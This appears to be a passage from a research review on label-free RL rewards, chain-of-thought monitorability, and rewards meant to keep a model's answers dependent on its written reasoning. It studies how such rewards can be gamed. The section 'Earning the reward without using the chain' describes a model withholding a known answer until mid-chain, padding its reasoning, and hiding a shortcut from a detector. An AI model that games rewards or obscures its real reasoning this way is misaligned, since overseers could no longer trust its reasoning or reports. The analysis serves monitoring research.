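The gains came early and depended on the training data. Training on mathematics raised the score by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps, but the best later score was 0.04 below that peak. Training on instruction-following problems gave the largest early gain, 0.17. Monitorability did not reliably improve as ability increased, and sometimes the two moved in opposite directions.

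To explain the gains, Xiong and colleagues compared checkpoints from across training. Checkpoints with lower entropy, meaning more predictable output, usually had higher monitorability. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the correlation between entropy and monitorability was about −0.82. Monitorability also rose with attention from the chain and answer to the prompt, but it tended to fall as attention from the answer to the chain increased. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the gains came mainly from sharper output distributions and greater attention to the prompt rather than stronger causal reliance on the reasoning.

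Attention is weak evidence about causes, as the paper acknowledges, and one of its tests complicates its overall conclusion. The test changed the conclusion at the end of a reasoning chain and checked whether the answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints whose answers followed the changed conclusion more reliably were usually also more monitorable. For the smaller model, the relationship varied between tasks. This suggests that monitorability and some form of dependence can improve together. But the test shows only that the model uses the stated conclusion, which it could have guessed before reasoning.

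These findings matter for label-free training because its rewards sharpen the model's distribution by design. He et al. treat rewards based on a model's own outputs as ways of sharpening its initial distribution. A confidence reward directly lowers the entropy of the text, while a consensus reward lowers the entropy of the answers. If sharpening alone makes chains easier to monitor, label-free training could make them easier to monitor even if the answers depend on them no more than before, or even less.

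This must have a limit. A model that answers 1 to every question has very low answer entropy, but its chains contain no useful information about its answers. Hints would rarely change those answers, and Xiong and colleagues leave out tests in which hints change fewer than 5% of the outputs. The most collapsed models would therefore be excluded instead of getting a low score.

In their experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average monitorability was 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems but only 0.21 after training on hard ones. They suspect that correct answers were too rare on the hard problems for gold rewards to sharpen the distribution. Training on the hard problems with majority-vote rewards could test this, because the model would receive rewards even when correct answers were rare. If monitorability then rose without any gain in accuracy, sharpening would be the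 likely cause. An early-answering test on the same checkpoints would show whether the answers' dependence on written reasoning had changed as well.

Sharpening also makes CIR harder to interpret. Suppose a model gives its final answer a probability of 0.1 when the chain is cut early and 0.5 after the full chain. The divergence at that cut is about 0.15. If training raises only the full-chain probability to 0.95, the divergence grows to 0.62. If it raises both probabilities to 0.95, the divergence is 0. A confidence reward could have either effect, so researchers should report the probabilities at each cut as well as the average.

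### What carries over to label-free rewards

Neither gold-answer rewards nor majority-vote rewards depend on the written reasoning. So where a model can learn a task without that reasoning, and training on gold answers did not keep its answers dependent on it, there is no reason to expect training on a majority vote to do so.

The two rewards diverge when an early guess is wrong. Suppose that in half of eight rollouts the model guesses 12 immediately, and in the other half it calculates. On one question 12 is correct, and three of the four calculations reach it. On a harder question the correct answer is 15, and the calculations give 15, 15, 14 and 18. The average advantages are:

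| Question | Reward | Guessing | Calculating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 is correct | Gold | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| 12 is correct | Consensus | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| 15 is correct | Gold | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 15 is correct | Consensus | +1.00 | −1.00 |

On the easier question, both rewards reinforce guessing because the guess is more reliable than the calculation. This may be how gold rewards reduced CIR on tasks that the model could learn to answer directly. On the harder question, gold rewards reinforce calculation instead, while majority-vote rewards still reinforce the guess. Consensus training could therefore make answers depend less on written reasoning for problems where gold rewards would preserve or increase that dependence. The result would be different if the careful calculations agreed more often than the guesses did.

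How often consensus training meets the harder case, and whether its effects add up, is an empirical matter. Wilson and colleagues calculate how much misdirection remains when the errors from wrong majority answers do not cancel. As the batch grows, the misdirected part of the update, relative to the gold update, approaches:

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

Here ε is the share of questions whose majority answer is wrong, s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the error and the gold gradient, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how well each aligns across questions. If the errors on different questions are unrelated, ρ_e and the limit are both 0. If 30% of the majority answers are wrong and the errors are as large and as well aligned as the gold gradients, the limit is 0.3.

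Many questions could together reinforce a habit of guessing early, so its effects might not cancel. Wilson and colleagues found little sign of such a shared error at the start of training. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority-vote errors were about 30 to 60 times less aligned than the gold gradients, and no more aligned than expected from a random reward. The gold-reward results are therefore a reasonable guide to the early stages of consensus training on large, varied batches, but a poorer guide to long runs or to training repeatedly on a few test questions.

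Gold-reward experiments are also a poorer guide to confidence rewards. Wilson and colleagues found that rewards favouring one kind of response on every question, such as confident responses, matched the gold update measurably less well. In a related check, randomly reversing up to 30% of the gold rewards preserved the update's direction, but reversing the same share according to response length did not. A confidence reward similarly favours certain kinds of text whatever the question. This could make answers more or less dependent on the written reasoning, and a gold-reward experiment cannot show which.

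Rahman and colleagues replaced the gold answer for some share of the training problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. This resembles consensus training when the majority vote is wrong, except that the target stays fixed. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers corrupted, while Llama models got worse from 50% onwards. In mathematics, the Llama model's training reward rose almost as fast with corrupted answers as with correct ones. The model could have learned the wrong answers directly from the questions, or it could have learned faulty steps that led to them, in which case its answers would still depend on its written reasoning. An early-answering test on the corrupted problems would distinguish the two.

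Label-free training may also be less likely to produce the large improvements that accompanied a rise in CIR. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a single question, rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Updates from other questions can still change which answer is most likely, so large gains are possible, but even the TTRL run on AIME 2024 gained only 27 points.

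The starting model probably matters for both kinds of reward. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Base on 43,500 mathematics problems before training it with majority votes. When the fine-tuning examples included full reasoning, the model improved substantially under majority voting and more of its chains supported their answers, but it did not improve this way when examples for the same problems contained only final solutions. Yu and colleagues' worked examples had a similar benefit under gold rewards, and the answers also came to depend more on the chain. Measuring CIR on Rahman and colleagues' models before and after the majority-vote stage could test whether this also happens under majority voting.

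## Rewards that penalise settling early

Rewards for correct or popular answers do not reliably keep answers dependent on written reasoning, so some researchers have tried rewarding the dependence itself. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, by Gai, Zeng and colleagues, describes a reward for reasoning chains that reach their answer gradually. CoVo does the opposite, giving its highest reward to chains that favour their final answer from the start. Nearly all methods that reward dependence on reasoning still use gold answers somewhere, which would make them harder to add to label-free training.

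### Early settling and flawed reasoning

Gai and colleagues first checked whether chains that settle early contain worse reasoning. They cut each chain at eleven evenly spaced points, sampled several forced answers at each, and recorded the share that matched the model's final answer. They call this series of shares a confidence trajectory. They classed a chain as progressively confident if its trajectory tended to rise, with a rank correlation of at least 0.4 between share and position, and as prematurely confident otherwise.

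The chains came from two 32-billion-parameter models, and OpenAI's o3-mini checked each statement for logical flaws.

| Questions | Flaws per chain, premature | Flaws per chain, progressive |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries and similar puzzles) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

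The abstract calls premature confidence a strong predictor of flaws, which fits only the CommonsenseQA results well. On MuSR, progressive chains contained flaws more often than premature ones at some other thresholds. Wrong answers do not explain the whole gap on CommonsenseQA, because even among correctly answered questions, 10.0% of premature chains contained a flaw, compared with 4.8% of progressive ones.

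The rank correlation shows whether a trajectory rises but gives little information about when. If forced answers match the final one at every cut except the first, the correlation is 0.5, so a chain that settles within its first tenth still counts as progressive. The comparison is therefore mostly between chains that moved the model towards its answer at some point and chains that never did.

The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the written reasoning. Asked what committing murder could prevent someone from doing, the model wrote that murder does not prevent someone from going to jail but probably causes it, and then chose "go to jail". This resembles the majority-vote rollout that worked out −5/3 and answered 1. It is evidence about whether answers depend on the reasoning, as well as about soundness, because the answer did not follow the conclusion the model had just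 written. Another example is less convincing. Asked which idea a man called James might not like, the model wrote that he would probably favour "control model" and answered "manual". The researchers count this as a contradiction, but the answer seems consistent with the reasoning because the question asks what James would dislike.

Gai and colleagues studied how early settling develops by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with gold rewards on Countdown, a task that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 467, 55 and 524 can make 936 as (467 + 524) − 55. At some checkpoints, the model wrote only an equation, with no reasoning. When the researchers asked one of these checkpoints to write out its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 problems and its chains contained 169 flaws. A checkpoint that still wrote out its reasoning solved 98, with 2 flaws.

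In one case, the first checkpoint had to make 4 from four ones. It wrote that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, then answered (1 + 0) + (1 + 1), which equals 3 and uses a zero it had not been given. The answer evidently did not come from the written reasoning. But the model no longer wrote such reasoning unprompted, so the unfamiliar request may have caused some of the errors.

Long chains could also settle early. Among 100 chains from a checkpoint that wrote full reasoning, 37.3% of the premature chains and 11.8% of the progressive ones had flaws, using a threshold of 0.5. Only 17 chains were progressive, so the 11.8% is two chains.

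### How the penalty works

The training method, progressive confidence shaping, adds a term to GRPO. For each rollout, the program cuts the chain at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and records the share of forced answers, c, that match the gold answer at each cut. It multiplies these shares by fixed weights and subtracts the result from the rollout's advantage:

$$\tilde{A} = A - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k c_k, \qquad w = (0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.3,\ -0.5)$$

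The coefficient η sets the strength of the penalty. The weights add up to zero, so if the model is confident in the correct answer throughout, the weighted sum is 0. If its confidence rises evenly from 0 to 1, the sum is:

$$0(0.5) + 0.2(0.3) + 0.4(0.1) - 0.6(0.1) - 0.8(0.3) - 1(0.5) = -0.70$$

Subtracting a negative number raises the advantage, so with η = 1 this chain gains a bonus of 0.70. The "penalty" is therefore mostly a bonus for becoming more confident. It lowers the advantage only when the model leans towards the correct answer early and then moves away from it. A chain that was confident throughout is still at a disadvantage compared with chains that earn the bonus.

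A sudden jump in accuracy can earn a higher reward than a steady rise. If no forced answers are correct at the first three cuts and all are correct at the last three, the sum is −0.90, the lowest possible. Scalena and colleagues found that confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which suits this reward.

Gai and colleagues write in the abstract that the method needs "no external labels", but the training signal compares every forced answer with the gold answer. The method needs no labels for individual reasoning steps, which may be what they mean. They chose gold answers partly because it is awkward to check whether two open-ended answers are equivalent, and partly because a rollout that ends in a wrong answer can then earn credit if an earlier forced answer was right.

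A label-free version could use the model's own final answer, as the study of flaws did. Suppose that the correct answer is 15:

| How the forced answer changes | Weighted sum, gold answer | Weighted sum, own final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 from the start | 0 | 0 |
| Shifts evenly from other answers to 15 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| 12 from the start | 0 | 0 |
| Shifts evenly to 12 without ever favouring 15 | 0 | −0.70 |
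| Reaches 15 halfway, then ends with 12 | −0.40 | −0.50 |

If the bonus is based on the model's own answer, moving gradually towards 12 earns the same bonus as moving gradually towards 15. That may be acceptable if the aim is only to keep answers dependent on the written reasoning, because an answer reached through a mistaken calculation still depends on it. But the bonus would no longer favour correct answers, so the accuracy gains below might not carry over.

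### What the bonus changed

On the harder of two Countdown settings, accuracy rose from 19.1% with ordinary GRPO to 61.1% with the bonus. An appendix lists the ordinary model's accuracy as about 30%, which would still leave a large gain. On the easier setting, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%.

Some of the gain on hard problems came from the extra information in the gold comparison. When Gai and colleagues applied the bonus only to correct rollouts, accuracy rose by 24.0 points instead of 42.0. The other 18 points probably came from wrong rollouts that had favoured the right answer at some point. The model can learn from these rollouts even when every rollout fails and ordinary GRPO provides no signal.

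The model trained without the bonus also seems to have settled on fixed answers. Given 128 attempts per problem, it solved only 24.0% of the hard problems at least once, barely more than with one attempt. The model trained with the bonus solved 81.2%.

The weighted sum, averaged over all chains, fell from −0.018 to −0.298 on the hard setting. Higher accuracy alone would lower this average, because chains that never approach the gold answer contribute 0. If all wrong chains contributed 0, the average for a correct chain would be about −0.09 without the bonus and −0.49 with it. Correct answers therefore seem to depend more on the chain with the bonus, at least by the measure used in training. The share of chains with flaws also fell, from 93.5% to 45.5%.

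Gains elsewhere were smaller. On science questions, accuracy rose by 4.1, 2.9 and 5.8 points for Qwen models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On AIME 2025, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 13 of the 30 problems (43.3%) at least once in 64 attempts, up from 11 (36.7%).

Gai and colleagues also put misleading hints in mathematics prompts and counted how often the chain mentioned them. With the bonus, a 7-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 15.2% to 22.2% on AIME and from 5.4% to 8.2% on GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K. This rate measures disclosure, although they present the increase as greater faithfulness. Their detector searched for phrases such as "the hint" or "professor" and counted a mention whether or not the model followed the hint.

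### How much reasoning helps, and how readily it appears

Gai and colleagues found that hard problems encourage models to guess early, even though an early guess is unlikely to be right. They explain this with two factors. Reasoning utility is how much more accurate a model is when it becomes confident gradually than when it settles early. Reasoning accessibility is how readily the model writes chains with gradually building confidence near the beginning of training. If it rarely writes such chains, GRPO has few to reinforce, however useful they would be.

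In a comparison of four versions of Countdown, two had similar utility, and of those two, the one with higher accessibility ended training with less early settling. The other two had similar accessibility, and the one with higher utility also had less early settling by the end. Across the tasks, accessibility fell with difficulty, while utility rose and then fell as problems became so hard that the model failed either way.

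This is suggestive, but it rests on two pairs of tasks. The estimate of utility is the accuracy gap between a model trained with η = 1 and one trained with η = −1. Reversing the sign encourages early settling, but it also gives a bonus of up to 0.90 to a chain that has the right answer early and then abandons it. Some of the gap may therefore come from training the second model to give up correct answers.

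Larger models also settled on answers earlier, even before reinforcement learning. On chemistry questions, the 8-billion-parameter model produced a larger share of prematurely confident chains than the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues similarly found that larger models depended less on their chains when solving addition problems.

If the reward is agreement instead of truth, utility is how much more often gradual chains match the majority than early guesses do. In the earlier example with a correct answer of 15, four rollouts guess 12 at once and four calculations give 15, 15, 14 and 18. Calculating raises the chance of being right from 0% to 50%, so utility is +50 points when the reward is truth. But it lowers the chance of matching the majority answer, 12, from 100% to 0%, so utility is −100 points when the reward is agreement. Utility would stay positive on questions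 where careful calculations match the majority more often than guesses do. Accessibility starts out the same under either reward, because it depends on the original model.

A label-free bonus might be too weak to reverse this. In the example, the guesses have a consensus advantage of +1.00 and the calculations −1.00. If every calculation earned the bonus for an even rise, η = 1 would raise their advantage only to −0.30, and training would still favour the guesses. Training would favour the calculations only if η were above about 2.9, but Gai and colleagues used values between 0.01 and 1.

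Once all rollouts agree, however, the consensus advantages are zero and even a small bonus determines the direction of training. A model that always answers 12 would then learn to approach 12 more gradually. The bonus could bring back written reasoning after the answer became fixed, without training the model to reconsider that answer.

### Removing the text after commitment

Parekh and Goyal's method, ProFIL, discourages reasoning steps after the commitment point and leaves that point unchanged. It first cuts the original model's chains after every step and forces an answer, to find the earliest point at which that answer is correct. It labels all later steps as performative. A probe learns to predict these labels from the model's internal activations and is then frozen.

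During training, the program feeds each rollout's text to a frozen copy of the original model. If the probe's average score for the steps, p̄, reaches a threshold τ, the rollout gets no reward and has no direct effect on the update:

$$\tilde{r} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \bar{p} < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both the labels and the original reward r require gold answers. Parekh and Goyal report that ProFIL reduced performative text by 11% to 100% across four domains, but the 100% figure represents 3 of 500 school mathematics chains falling to none. The clearest change was on LiveCodeBench, where they also tested a penalty on length:

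| Training | Chains flagged as performative | Final accuracy | Average characters of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward only | 0.267 | 21.4% | 12,382 |
| Gold reward with length penalty | 0.374 | 22.9% | 11,349 |
| ProFIL | 0.076 | 18.3% | 11,875 |

The length penalty produced the shortest chains but raised the flagged share from 0.267 to 0.374. It discourages all text equally, so it can remove calculation and leave repetition. In one example, it halved the length of the reasoning, but the model kept re-deriving its solution and introduced a bug.

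The flagged share comes from the same probe used in training, so Parekh and Goyal also had GPT-4.1 rate 100 LiveCodeBench rollouts from each model. The share it rated as faithful rose from 49% to 73%. ProFIL's effect on accuracy is less clear. Its accuracy peaked at 37% during training, compared with 30% for the baseline, but its final model solved 24 of the 131 test problems and the baseline solved 28.

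ProFIL and the bonus for gradual confidence can favour different chains. Suppose a model works out its answer in 200 tokens and then restates it for another 200. ProFIL discourages the restatement, but the bonus encourages it. With the weights that Gai and colleagues use, the 400-token chain earns a bonus of 0.90 because it settles halfway through, while the 200-token chain settles at its end and earns 0.50.

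When the model can produce the answer before it writes any reasoning, ProFIL favours a very short chain. This makes chain length a better guide to how much writing the answer required, but it does not make the answer depend more on the remaining text. Cutting the later text would still raise measured dependence under any metric that uses fractions of the chain.

A label-free version could define commitment by the model's own final answer and apply the filter to a consensus reward. A rollout that guessed 12 and stopped would pass the filter, and it would get the full reward if most rollouts did the same.

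### Rewarding a change in the answer

Yu and colleagues tried adding CIR, their early-answering measure, to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\mathrm{CIR}$$

Measuring CIR at every tenth of the chain instead of after every token saved computation. Unlike the outcome reward, the CIR term doesn't need gold answers, because it compares the model only with its own answer. With β = 1, CIR rose and final accuracy was about the same as with the outcome reward alone. The chains also became more informative to another model that had to infer the answer from them. On tasks that the original model almost never solved, the CIR term did not reliably improve accuracy.

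CIR favours later commitment than the bonus for gradual confidence does. For chains with a correct answer, the two rewards compare as follows:

| When the model settles | Bonus for gradual confidence, η = 1 | CIR at every tenth |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly through the chain | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Suddenly, halfway through | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Suddenly, at the end | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A program could add CIR to a consensus reward without gold answers. It would then reward late commitment to a wrong answer as much as late commitment to the right one.

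Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, reward each step according to how much it raises the log-probability of the gold answer Y:

$$C_k = \log p(Y \mid q, h_1, \dots, h_k) - \log p(Y \mid q, h_1, \dots, h_{k-1})$$

Here q is the question and h₁ to h_k are the steps so far. One version of PACR rewards the share of steps with a positive gain, and a denser version uses the size of the gains. The denser version raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 49.6% to 52.6%.

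The gains from all steps add up to the change in the answer's log-probability between the question alone and the full chain. Chains for the same question start from the same log-probability, so without discounting, the total depends only on how probable the answer is at the end. The timing of gains matters only through how PACR discounts or counts them. Counting the steps with positive gains would also favour a chain that splits one useful step into several small ones.

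Yoon and colleagues prove that when a model already knows the gold answer, the steps it writes raise that answer's log-probability on average. They take this as support for rewarding rising confidence. But the proof holds for any answer, including a wrong one, and a chain is post-hoc if the model writes it to match an answer it already knows. Confidence can therefore rise whether the model is deriving its answer or rationalising it. The main results concern accuracy and include no early-answering or perturbation test.

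### Training on disrupted chains

Swaroop and colleagues use perturbation tests to choose training examples. Their method, LIFT, replaces one step in a reasoning chain with an irrelevant fact and keeps the chain if the log-probability of the original answer falls by 0.5 to 8. It then fine-tunes the model on the new text that followed the replaced step. The measurement needs no gold answers, but LIFT appends them to the higher-scoring examples to protect accuracy.

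Cutting the chain had an average effect of 4.66 on GSM8K for Qwen3-8B trained with LIFT, compared with 3.47 for a version fine-tuned only for accuracy. On StrategyQA, the effects were 0.35 and 0.15 respectively. This is useful evidence because the training did not cut chains short. When the training put no weight on the gold answer, though, the model scored only 39.2% on GSM8K, compared with 86.7% for the standard method. The standard method also lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 50% to 41%, and the confidence intervals do not overlap, although Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss.

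Some of the added dependence may be undesirable. LIFT discards chains with a fall below 0.5, which often ignored the irrelevant fact or corrected for it, so it trains on cases in which the disruption succeeded. Before LIFT, replacing any step in Qwen3-4B's reasoning about happy hardcore at a funeral made no difference to its answer. Afterwards, it made the answer about 20 times less likely, even though the question is easy and an irrelevant fact gives no reason to doubt the answer.

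### Agreement among listeners

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes REMuL, a method that rewards a model when other models can follow its reasoning. REMuL cuts the reasoning at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and has three listener models continue from each cut. The reward is the number of the nine continuations that reach the original model's answer, so it needs no gold answers. A second stage fine-tunes the model on gold answers and leaves the reasoning tokens out of the loss.

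The experiments include versions trained only on listener agreement and only on gold rewards. This comes close to the comparison that is missing for consensus and confidence rewards, although the agreement here is among continuations by several models. The averages for Qwen3-14B on four sets of reasoning problems are:

| Training | Accuracy | AOC, early answering | AOC, adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
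| None beyond the original model | 51.3% | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1% | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Gold reward only | 54.0% | 0.389 | 0.680 |
| REMuL (agreement, then gold answers) | 53.0% | 0.462 | 0.728 |

On these measures, the label-free reward increased dependence and the gold reward reduced it. However, Sivakumaran and colleagues describe their early-answering measure in terms of accuracy at each cut, so less accurate models may get higher scores. That could account for part of the difference between the two rewards, but it does not explain the full method's result, because both accuracy and AOC rose.

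The result is somewhat surprising, since a model could maximise listener agreement by stating its answer in the first quarter of the chain. Using different models as listeners may have helped, because they may tend towards different guesses. When Sivakumaran and colleagues replaced the listeners with three copies of the original model, the improvement in acknowledging hints on one benchmark shrank from 2.6 to 0.6 percentage points. They did not report AOC for that version, where it would be especially informative because agreement among copies is closer to an ordinary consensus reward.

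### Earning the reward without using the chain

A model can satisfy a dependence reward by changing how it behaves when interrupted. Suppose it recognises from the question alone that the answer is 12, but gives other answers when forced to answer before the midpoint and 12 when forced to answer after it. It earns the maximum bonus of 0.90 for gradual confidence and a CIR of about 0.50, even though it did not need the chain to find the answer. The program does not train directly on the forced answers, but they come from the same parameters as the chain, so training could still change these answers.

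Probes of the model's internal activations might reveal an answer it withholds in this way. Researchers could also ask for the answer without a chain of thought, with a prompt unlike the one used in training. If the model does well under the new prompt but badly when the training program interrupts it, it has probably learned to withhold its answer.

Penalising early answers could also remove a warning sign. TRACE, a detection method from Wang and colleagues, flags models that can earn the reward at the start of the reasoning chain. Training against early answers might hide this ability and leave the shortcut in place.

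Padding is a simpler way to raise the score. If a 200-token chain settles after 50 tokens, its CIR is about 0.2. Adding 100 tokens that restate the question at the beginning moves that point to token 150 of 300 and raises the CIR to about 0.4, although the calculation has not changed. Yu and colleagues checked for repeated questions when they rewarded informative chains, but they were testing how much another model could infer from the text, not whether padding had raised CIR.

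*Why2Speak* (2026) tested a reward for dependence on the reasoning in models that can either act or abstain, and found no measurable improvement over the original model or a reward for accuracy alone. Even the quantity the reward targeted did not improve, so the experiments do not demonstrate gaming. The proposed explanation is that removing or altering the reasoning mostly disturbed the format, so a model could satisfy the reward by depending on the presence of a reasoning section while ignoring its content. Comparing the original reasoning with filler of the same length would help distinguish dependence on the content from dependence on the section being there. Results also varied more between repeated runs of the accuracy reward than between the different rewards, so a single run could easily be misleading.

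Gold answers limit what a model can gain from these tricks, because it still has to be right to get the full reward. With a consensus reward and a bonus based on the model's own answer, every rollout could withhold the same wrong answer until halfway through the chain, match the majority and earn the full bonus. An early-answering test with the same prompt would show high dependence on the chain, so researchers would need a test that the training had not used. For example, they could change a number in the chain and check whether the answer changes to match.
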